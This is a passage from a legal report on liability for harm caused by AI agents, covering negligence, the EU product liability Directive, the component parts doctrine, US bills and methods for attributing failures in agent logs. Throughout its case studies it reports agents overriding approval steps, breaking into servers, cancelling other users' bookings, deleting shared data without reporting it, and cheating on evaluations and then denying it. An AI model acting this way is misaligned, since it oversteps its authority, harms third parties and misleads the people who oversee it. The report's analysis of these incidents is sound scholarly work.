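| Cloud provider (Z) | The security of its own servers | Standard security; perhaps measures aimed at agents | It met the industry standard and was the target of the attack |

Alice has the strongest defence. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and few such users would have written a safeguard into every task. The agent's written reasoning also helps her on causation, because it suggests that the agent understood her rule and set it aside. A better-worded rule would probably have made no difference. Such reasoning is imperfect evidence, but here it is consistent with what the agent did.

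The same evidence counts against Y. If the agent could decide that Alice was unavailable, then Y's software did not enforce the approval step and only asked the model to follow it. Y could not have listed every dangerous act in advance, but it could have programmed the agent to stop and report when a service it needs is down, although some classes would have been missed as a result.

Members disagreed about the model provider's duties. Some would limit them to general risks, because the model serves too many purposes for the provider to foresee each one. Others stressed that the provider has the most control over how the model behaves. The disagreement matters less in this case than it might in others, because breaking into a server is wrong in nearly every use of a personal assistant. A model provider can therefore test for it without knowing anything about Alice or her class.

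Z is a claimant, but contributory negligence (a victim's own carelessness) could reduce what it recovers. It is also a possible defendant, because the customers whose documents leaked had trusted it to protect them. The group assumed that Z's security was adequate. It thought that whether a host must also guard against agents might depend on whether the host knew about or wanted visits from them, and that the answer might change as agents become common.

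### When the tool works as designed

In IMDA's case, the tool provider supplies the layer between the model and the browser. The model looks at a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the tool performs it. The tool had no fault, performed each action correctly, and was not used without permission. The group therefore asked only whether its provider should have added safeguards, and thought this might depend on how the agent broke in. If the agent went through a website already known to be harmful, the provider could have blocklisted that site.

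A provider can answer a claim that its tool malfunctioned by showing that the tool worked as designed, but that does not answer a claim that a careful company would have designed it differently. Railway's API also did what its designers intended when it deleted PocketOS's volume. The two providers are in different positions because they received different information about what each command would do. Railway received a command named volumeDelete with the volume's identifier, so it had enough information to recognize that the result would be destructive and to hold the command for 48 hours. The browser tool received only coordinates, which do not show whether a click will accept a cookie notice or submit a stolen password.

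The tool provider controls the browser, so it could learn more by inspecting each page and guessing what a click would do. But it would then be monitoring everything its customers' agents read, including documents like Alice's, and would sometimes block legitimate work. A court might reasonably decide that the duty of care requires these checks from a company that sells a narrow tool, such as one for bank transfers, but not from the provider of a general browser tool. The more a command shows about its consequences, the harder it is for the tool provider to argue that only the model had the information to predict them. A log of exactly what the tool received would therefore be the best evidence for or against the provider.

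### The gym waitlist in Australia

Three months after the group's paper, a similar incident allegedly happened in Australia. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man's AI assistant found a security flaw in his gym's booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that users could cancel each other's reservations and removed a stranger from the list. In a later article on liability, Axios wrote that the agent "allegedly hacked the booking system".

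That caution is sensible. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* says the man, whom it calls Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which led many readers to doubt his story. The public evidence is largely his account and his conversation with the agent, in which the agent reported that he had moved from fourth place to third and that it could not put the other customer back. The booking company's server log would show whether his account sent the cancellation. Andrew reportedly ran the free program OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude, but nobody has specified the exact model, so a claimant could not compare its behaviour with any published test.

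If the account is true, the company behind the booking software is in a worse position than Z, which had standard security. The booking system reportedly never checked whether the person cancelling a booking owned it. Any customer with some technical skill could have exploited the lack of this basic check without an AI agent.

Andrew is also more exposed to liability than Alice. She asked for a place in a class that had not yet opened, while he asked to move up a queue, which normally happens only when someone ahead drops out. By then the agent had already got him bookings that the system should have refused, though he may not have understood how. Still, a reasonable user might have asked how it proposed to move him up before letting it try. And since he was running OpenClaw himself, no company like Y had chosen the tools and approval settings for him.

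The day after the story broke, the Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the country on cyber security, published guidance (ASD 2026). It told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve actions, particularly where other users or outside services are involved. It told organisations that develop software to scan it for vulnerabilities and to authenticate users properly. Such guidance doesn't create a legal duty, but courts often consider it when deciding what a reasonable person would have done. It would count for more against someone who ignored it in September than against Andrew, who acted before it existed.

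### Does it matter that nobody foresaw the method?

Y would probably argue that nobody could have expected a booking assistant to attack a cloud provider. IMDA's group found it arguable that the break-in was an abnormal escalation from everyday errands. But the law generally requires only that the *type* of harm was foreseeable, not the way it came about. The group gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its owner may not have foreseen theft but should have foreseen that the agent could cause others financial loss, if only through bad trades.

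One authority for this rule is the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were playing there when a lamp fell in and caused an unforeseeable explosion, which burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a factory escaped liability after a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted over a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and much depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm.

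Whether the leak from Z's servers was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. Y's agent handled personal data every day, so "exposure of personal data" was foreseeable, but "identity theft suffered by strangers after an assistant broke into a data centre" was not. The broader description seems better for the leak, because largely the same precautions protect Alice's data and everybody else's from a misbehaving agent. A broad description is less convincing for Z's downtime, which people do not normally associate with booking a class.

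Some members of the group argued that because everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, anyone who builds, deploys or uses one has foreseen that it may act unexpectedly and has accepted the risk. This argument has some merit, especially where a company chose to give an agent more freedom than its task needed. But taken literally, it would make every harm foreseeable, and remoteness would no longer limit liability. It also doesn't tell a company which precautions to take, because "agents may act unexpectedly" is true of every agent. The group concluded that foreseeability would remain an issue unless somebody defined the type of harm.

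Specific knowledge is a better basis. A member of the group described a real coding agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and released the fix. Alice's agent did much the same thing, and a company that had heard of the earlier incident could hardly call it unforeseeable that an agent would proceed without approval while the approver was asleep.

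What a company should have foreseen depends on the date of its decision, because evidence of this sort accumulated quickly during 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute said all five frontier models it had tested on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) puts the rate at 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, counting cases where a model went outside the task or broke its rules, for instance by attacking systems that were not its target. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying, and wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. An agent that attacks something else to get past an obstacle is very close to the one in Alice's case. The PocketOS deletion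 came three months before these results.

### What a company choosing a model could have known

Deployers and system providers often choose among several models, and a bad choice can itself be careless. Until recently they had little independent information to help them choose. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

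In one scenario, which resembles the PocketOS deletion, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. If a company read this in December, let a model with a high rate delete shared files and then lost some, it could not easily claim that it had no warning. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Gray Swan intends the tracker partly to help businesses judge the risk of deploying particular models, and a claimant's lawyer would use it for a similar purpose.

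The figures are limited evidence. They come from Gray Swan's scenarios, not the company's own tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so a buyer can't check how closely they match its own work. Fooling a scoring system also counts as cheating, although it may harm nobody outside the test. A deployer that gave a high-scoring model read-only access might be taking less risk than one that gave Astra an account-wide token.

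Choosing the best model would not make harm unforeseeable either. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating in each run, the chance of at least one cheat in 500 runs would be 1 − 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or about 98%. A business that runs an agent thousands of times should expect some misconduct whichever model it picks, and should limit the agent's permissions accordingly. The choice of model is still relevant to breach, because it affects how much misconduct to expect.

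The tracker may have more effect on model providers. A claimant has to show what a reasonable provider would have achieved, and one way is to point to competitors that did much better. Google's own Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The provider of a model with a higher rate would now have to explain the difference. It could reasonably answer that its model is cheaper, older or made for other work, and that a low rate on one test is weak evidence of overall safety.

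### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

Gabison and Xian base their argument for holding providers liable on the economics of accidents. If a loss falls on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, that party will take the precaution whenever it is worth taking. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Herbosch (2025) calls an AI system's developer the "least cost avoider" in most cases. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and they can spread the cost through their prices.

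The related Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, helps courts decide whether a defendant was negligent. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the loss. The test works well enough for one defendant, but when there are several, it can classify all of them as negligent.

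Take a simplified version of the PocketOS deletion, with invented figures. A cloud host has 1,000 customers that use a certain coding agent. Each customer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing its live database to the agent, and such a loss costs $60,000. The expected loss is $60 per customer, or $60,000 a year in total. Three parties could do something about it:

- The host could delay deletions, at a cost of $15,000 a year.
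- The maker of the coding agent could require confirmations, which would cost users $30,000 a year in lost time.
- Each customer could spend $40 a year checking its tokens, which comes to $40,000.

If any one of the three precautions would prevent the $60,000 loss by itself, every party that did nothing was careless, because each precaution costs less than $60,000. But one precaution is enough, and taking all three would cost $85,000 to prevent $60,000 of losses.

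Which precaution is cheapest depends on how many customers the court considers. In a lawsuit about a single customer, the customer's $40 precaution looks trivial beside the host's $15,000 delay. Across all customers, the host's delay is by far the cheapest option. Because a trial focuses on one accident, courts tend to overstate what the victim should have done.

The value of each precaution also depends on the others. Suppose the delay would prevent only nine losses in ten, because sometimes nobody notices in time. The remaining expected loss is $6,000 a year, too little to justify the cost of either confirmations or token checks. Whether the agent's maker was careless then depends on whether it could reasonably rely on the host to have a delay. In the real case, Railway's dashboard had a delay but its API did not, so a company that knew only the dashboard might have relied on a safeguard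 the API lacked.

Knowledge of a risk matters as much as the cost of preventing it. PocketOS could have deleted its token in seconds, but Crane says nobody there knew what the token could do. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who did much to develop the theory, later asked which party was best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. Under that test, Railway is the best candidate for the PocketOS deletion because it knew what its tokens could do, had apparently seen a customer make the same mistake, and already offered the remedy elsewhere. Alice's case has no obvious candidate, because Y, the model provider and perhaps Z could each have reduced the risk, but none had a cheap precaution that was certain to work.

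### Herbosch's case for existing law

Scholars disagree about how far negligence law can handle these problems. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025), the law journal article on which the Lawfare essay is based, argues that much of the literature treats AI as more exceptional than it is. Agents are imperfect, opaque and hard to predict, but so are many medical treatments, and courts have long dealt with those. On this view, tort law needs targeted adjustments rather than a new regime.

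Both versions give users a substantial share of responsibility. In Herbosch's view, a doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and relies on it blindly should answer for the result, and a user's responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. Otherwise, developers might hold back useful but imperfect tools. This approach would place less responsibility on Alice than on a hospital. It gives no reason to burden Z's other customers, who never chose to rely on an agent.

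Herbosch would handle uncertain causation by borrowing the doctrine of loss of chance from medical cases. Suppose experts agree that proper testing by Y would have prevented 40% of break-ins like the one at Z, and that Z lost $100,000. Under the ordinary rule, Z gets nothing, because better testing would probably not have prevented the break-in. Under loss of chance, Z gets $40,000. The proposal is attractive for systems that behave differently from run to run, but someone would have to estimate the percentage, and the doctrine is less settled than Herbosch implies. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), for example, the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of recovery from cancer.

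In the Lawfare essay, Herbosch argues that existing law is the right place to start. Herbosch concedes, however, that existing tort law does not fully provide the right incentives, that victims struggle to prove their claims without some presumption in their favour, and that more capable agents may eventually require more fundamental reform. The essay also calls for stricter treatment of developers for poor training data, which is a matter for product liability.

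No published reply seems to answer Herbosch directly, but others have addressed the same questions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness while the norms of reasonable AI safety are still forming. Calo nevertheless expects negligence liability to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks the difficulty of proof is often overstated. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

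Lior's inference works for the car largely because one company is usually responsible for how it drives. An agent's break-in also suggests that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model provider, Y or anyone at all was at fault. Some members of IMDA's group thought the common law could handle this evidence problem as it has handled earlier ones, while others believed that agents made proof harder than anything courts had faced.

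Another objection to the comparison with products is that Herbosch's article covers only systems that perform "specific, targeted tasks", which does not describe a general assistant like Alice's well. The maker of a targeted system such as a diagnostic tool can measure its error rate and tell the doctor. But Y could not have given Alice an error rate for booking classes that included the chance of a break-in at her cloud provider, so she could not have made the informed choice that Herbosch's division of responsibility depends on.

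The group also considered that everyone in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care. The essay suggests that society should sometimes bear part of the risk of a technology whose benefits will be widely shared. Negligence law does this only crudely, by leaving the loss with Z and the customers whose documents leaked.

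## Legal theories based on defective products and strict liability

Product liability might help the cloud provider and its customers in Alice's case even if everybody took reasonable care, because it depends on the state of the product. If a bottle explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler pays for the injury even if it ran its factory well. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law covers that kind of harm. For AI agents, the last requirement may defeat the most claims, because the harm they cause is mostly lost data and wasted money, while product liability developed to deal with injured people and damaged belongings.

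### What records can show about a defect

American courts generally recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. In many states, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, while other states ask whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger. The tests for design and warning defects are often similar to the test for negligence, because the court compares what the company did with what it could reasonably have done.

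Complaints about agents will mostly concern design and warnings, and permission records are good evidence of both.

| Alleged defect | Records that support the claim | Records that weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation before a destructive act | A log with no approval entry, and software with no setting that requires one | Settings in which the customer turned confirmations off |
| Default scope too broad | A token with default settings and access far beyond its purpose | A creation screen that offered a narrower token, which the customer declined |
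| No warning | The documentation and screens as they stood that day | A clear warning at the point where the customer made the choice |

In the PocketOS case, the claim about scope looks fairly strong, because Railway's narrower project tokens and the delay on its dashboard are evidence that a safer design was feasible. The claim about warnings is weaker, because Railway's documentation did warn about the deletion command, although Crane says it did not warn about what the token could do.

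A single log is much better evidence of a missing confirmation step than of a defective model. The step is missing from every run, whereas a model's tendency to break rules can only be measured over many runs. The log of a mistaken deletion looks just as bad whether the model makes that mistake once in 10,000 tasks or once in ten, and the claimant would need tests or other customers' logs to tell the difference. Claimants therefore have a practical reason to blame the software around the model, which pushes liability towards system and tool providers even when the model made the worst decision.

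### The EU's new Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the Directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Victims will sue under the national laws that implement it. In a state that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

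Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. But agents change often, and the new Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. If a company gives an old agent a new model in 2027, the new Directive probably applies, provided the change makes the agent more dangerous and alters its performance in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

Article 4(1) lists software as a product. Under the recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The Directive does not cover services as such, but Article 4(4) counts a "related service" as a component. Article 4(3) defines this as a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The airline's reservation API might qualify, since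 the travel agency's agent cannot cancel a flight without it.

Much then depends on whether the component was within the "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a component is within that control if the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to someone else integrating it. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not agree merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands, or failing to forbid a component.

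| Company | When it can be liable |
|---|---|
| System provider | The agent is defective, even if the cause is a component within its control (Article 8(1)) |
| Model provider | The model is a defective component, integrated within the system provider's control, and made the agent defective (Article 8(1)(b)) |
| Tool provider or host platform | As for the model provider, if its software or service is a component; or if it supplied a defective product in its own right |
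| Deployer | It developed the agent for its own use (Article 4(10)(c)), or substantially modified it outside the manufacturer's control and then put it into service (Article 8(2)) |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU (Article 8(1)(c)) |

A travel agency that builds its own booking agent is a manufacturer, but one that buys the same agent ordinarily is not. Importers matter because several leading model providers are American. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects the makers of OpenClaw. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

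Article 11(1)(f) gives a component maker a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Suppose Y's built-in instructions had told the model never to interrupt a user at night. If the model provider had kept those instructions, it could produce them and argue that the model did not ask Alice because of Y's design. An ordinary manufacturer may instead try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult for an agent that breaks rules to get past an obstacle, at least since July 2026, when the UK's tests found such behaviour in every model they covered.

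### When an agent is defective under the Directive

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, so Alice's technical knowledge would not matter. The recitals address two arguments that companies like Y rely on. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect, so Y's warning about unexpected actions is nearly useless as a defence. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

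Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes a machine's user makes when not concentrating. The run of one-second approvals might help Cursor against a negligence claim, but under the European Union rules it could also show that people predictably stop reading the requests and that a safe design would not rely on approval requests.

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market, so a claimant could not win simply by showing that Gray Swan had measured a lower rate of cheating in a rival model. Showing that Railway added a delay after the accident would not be enough either. The delay already in its dashboard is more useful evidence, because it affected what customers could expect from Railway at the time.

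### Who may claim, and for what

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under Article 5, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes the defective product itself, property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes. Property with mixed use is therefore covered, but the recitals exclude professional data even if the owner also uses it privately. The recitals also state that purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

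Few of the harms described so far would qualify. The traveller who paid $900 for another ticket suffered a purely financial loss. The people whose documents leaked from Z's servers have a privacy complaint, and Mobley's complaint is about discrimination. Herbosch's hospital patient, injured after a doctor relied on a diagnostic tool, would qualify. So would a family whose assistant erased ten years of photographs when asked to tidy a laptop. Their claim would include the cost of restoring the files, but if they had a free backup, they may have no financial loss.

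Member states may not add stricter or looser rules within the Directive's scope, but victims can still bring claims in contract and negligence. For victims who qualify under it, the Directive makes proof easier through disclosure and presumptions, and it prevents companies from contracting out of their liability to the victim. It leaves recourse between companies largely to national law.

### The American rule on component parts

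American law protects component makers more than the Directive does. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise, the company that designed the finished product is responsible for how its parts work together.

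The component parts doctrine spares suppliers of general-purpose materials from studying everything their customers make. DuPont, for example, was not held liable for jaw implants that another company had made with its Teflon, because the material was suitable for many uses and DuPont had not designed the implant. A model provider would compare its model to Teflon. The comparison works fairly well when the harm results from the system provider's poor choice of tools or a missing approval step. It works less well when the model selects a harmful action, because the claimant can then argue that the model was a defective component.

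Some agents pick their tools while running, but the doctrine, as Srinivasan points out, assumes fixed parts that somebody selected in advance. A court would have to decide whether the developer of the coordinating agent is the "assembler" of a product whose parts it never specified.

Suppose the travel agency's agent finds a hotel-booking agent run by another company and asks for a room on "3/4", meaning 3 April. The hotel agent uses the American order and books 4 March. Both formats are common, so neither component is clearly defective. The hotel agent's provider did not take part in the integration and may never have heard of the travel agency, so under a strict reading, nobody designed the combination that failed.

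The better approach is to treat the coordinating agent's ability to choose partners as part of its own design. A court can then ask whether a safe agent would have confirmed the date in words before booking, without deciding who assembled what. The Directive may lead to the same result. The system provider probably does not control a tool that the agent finds by itself, so it would not be liable for defects in the tool. But Article 7(2)(d) requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used together with the agent, and confusion over a date is easy to foresee.

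### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A Florida lawsuit was an early test of a claim against the supplier behind an AI product. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. The founders had worked on conversational models at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed to the technology and supplied computing power. Google said it had not designed or managed the app.

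In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Yao cites a related Texas case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, which also named Google as a technology provider.

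The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google had made a component or whether anything it supplied was defective. Judge Conway's order shows only that such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

The order may help claimants less against an ordinary model provider. Garcia could point to shared history, staff and technology, but a provider that sells the same interface to thousands of customers has usually done nothing special to integrate its model into any one customer's product. Proof of substantial participation would come from contracts, engineering support records and joint design documents, while the action log would provide almost no evidence of it. However, the distinction between design and expression should cause less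 trouble with agents that act. When an agent deletes a storage volume, the harm comes from a command, so a court doesn't need to decide whether the output was protected speech.

### Purely financial loss and PocketOS

American tort law restricts claims for purely financial loss in two ways. A buyer whose product fails without injuring anyone or damaging other property must usually rely on its contract. The US Supreme Court adopted this rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), after faulty turbines left ship operators with repair bills and lost income, and most states have a version of it. Strangers face a separate restriction. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents from their homes. There are exceptions, for instance where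 the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant.

PocketOS could argue that its database was "other property", separate from the products that failed. Courts have not settled to what extent data count as property. In *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), a trucking company lost data and more than a day's use of its computer system when a disk drive failed. A federal appeals court, applying Minnesota law, held that the company had no claim in tort. The drive held the company's own records, much as Railway's volume held PocketOS's records.

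| Loss | US tort law | The Directive, if it applied |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's data, which Railway later recovered | Doubtful, and mostly a matter for its contracts | No: the claimant is a company and the data were professional |
| PocketOS's weekend of repair work | Usually left to contract | No, for the same reasons |
| Rental firms' missing bookings and extra labour | Usually nothing without damaged property or a special relationship | No: business losses |
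| A renter's cost of hiring another car | Usually nothing | No: a natural person, but a purely financial loss |

The Directive would not have applied anyway, because the deletion happened in April 2026. An identical accident in Paris in 2027 would have the same outcome.

Lawmakers have reasons to exclude business losses, since companies can bargain over risk and buy insurance, and the recitals mention the danger of too many lawsuits over data. That reasoning fits PocketOS, which chose its suppliers, better than it fits the rental firms, which apparently dealt only with PocketOS, the smallest of the companies involved.

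### The case for strict liability

Some writers would go further and make companies pay for harm by their agents without proof of a defect. The common law already does this for a few activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto the land is liable if it escapes and causes damage. Some members of IMDA's working group thought an escape was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, but others objected to calling agents dangerous. Singapore's product liability law is no substitute, since it covers only narrow cases such as consumer goods that breach safety standards.

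The group sketched a system in which the model provider, system provider and deployer would be jointly and severally liable from the start. They would then seek contribution from one another based on each one's share of responsibility, including how much control it had. Because those claims could take years to resolve, the law might name one company to pay first, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the harm. The group did not settle which company that should be.

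Victims would benefit most from strict liability because they would no longer have to trace a fault through training, system design and deployment. Supporters also expected users to trust agents more, and companies to define their products' tasks more narrowly and add safeguards. In Alice's case, Z and its customers could recover damages even if every company had been careful.

Opponents of strict liability worry that companies may leave the market if their liability has no limit. A defective kettle can hurt only a few people, whereas an agent that breaks into a cloud service may harm thousands. But strict liability need not cover every loss. The victim still has to prove causation, and the Directive shows how a legislature can exclude whole categories of harm. The objection is stronger for the provider of a browser tool that earns a few cents per session than for a large model provider.

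A second worry was that strict liability would weaken the incentive to take care by treating careful and careless companies alike. Members who disagreed answered that careful companies also knew agents were unpredictable when they chose to sell them. A simpler reply is that careful companies have fewer accidents to pay for. Suppose two system providers each face $100,000 a year in claims, and one spends $20,000 on testing that cuts its claims to $30,000. It now pays $50,000 in total, half as much as the other. Under a negligence rule, it could avoid paying the remaining $30,000, so it would have less reason to consider whether it should sell the agent for that task.

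The concern that users may supervise their agents less if companies always pay is harder to dismiss. Courts can reduce a careless victim's compensation, but the careless user and the victim are often different people. In the Australian gym case, the person who lost a place on the waitlist had done nothing wrong, and Andrew, the user, would have no reason to be more careful unless he also had to pay part of the compensation.

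### IMDA's middle options

The group considered several ways to narrow strict liability, without choosing among them.

Restricting strict liability to high-risk uses would keep it close to its traditional field, but its reach would depend heavily on how lawmakers define high risk. Booking a gym class and fixing code in a staging environment both sound harmless. A definition based on the agent's task would therefore have missed the PocketOS agent, while one based on its permissions, such as the power to delete live data or make payments, would have covered it.

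Monetary caps make liability easier to insure by limiting what victims can recover. If Z and its customers lost $4 million and shared a capped payment of $1 million in proportion to their losses, each would recover 25 cents per dollar lost.

A distance limit would make a company liable only to parties one or two "hops" away. The group did not define a hop, but on one plausible reading PocketOS is one hop from Cursor, the rental firms are two and their customers are three. A one-hop limit would then protect PocketOS, which could at least read Cursor's terms before agreeing to them, and exclude the rental firms and their customers, who had no such chance. This seems backwards if strict liability is meant to help people whom contracts cannot protect.

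A rule limited to business-to-consumer products would exclude PocketOS but include Alice's assistant. The rule would need to specify whether Z, a business that never bought the assistant, could still bring a claim.

### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on liability for AI agents. The most detailed proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for a claim against a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

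The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a claim by PocketOS. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes a right to sue for individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General, so PocketOS, as a company, might still be unable to sue. The bill assigns liability to developers and deployers of AI systems, so it might not cover Railway's API, which is not an AI system. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, and Barnes & Thornburg expect this to raise objections about fairness and due process.

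PRIA lists the bill as introduced, with no roll-call votes. Durbin is retiring, and the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Hawley's newer plan is narrower. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he called agents "a product", but his proposal would make companies liable only for *reckless* design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, and much harder to prove than a defect. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to adopt strict liability for developers instead. Roll Call described the bill as forthcoming, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), published the same day, reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had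 already introduced it. Graham also reported that the bill concerned hacking incidents, so it would suit Z better than PocketOS.

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Product liability and contract are both weakest for such claims. Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The Senate draft would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its wording, it could displace California's ban on the autonomy defence without giving victims a federal claim.

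Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, but it names no bill.

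## Proving which component failed, and what happens when the record is missing

A victim can usually show that an agent did the damage, but showing which company's component failed is much harder, even with a complete log. Engineers have the same problem when they debug an agent, and since 2025 researchers have measured how well people and software solve it. Their results suggest what an expert witness could prove if every company handed over its records. If records are missing, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what.

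### Finding the agent and the step

Much of this research uses the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work as a team, for example with one browsing the web and another assigning tasks. Three experts divided up the logs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step for each failure. The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took about 84 hours. The experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion.

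Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models. The models were best at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, with an accuracy of 53.5%. They were best at finding the step when they read one step at a time, but their accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

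By October 2026 scores had risen well above the earlier ones, with the method in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) naming the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. A model first works out which later steps used the output of each earlier one. The method then marks suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have rescued the task. The same model found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it read the whole log and answered directly. In one log, a browsing agent fetched a table of films at step 12, an assistant overlooked an entry in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The links between the steps led back to step 16, which the experts had also marked.

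On a newer benchmark, built by inserting known errors into agents' runs, DeFA identified the faulty step in 80.3% of the logs tested. Errors in real accidents are not inserted deliberately, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the accuracy to expect in a lawsuit.

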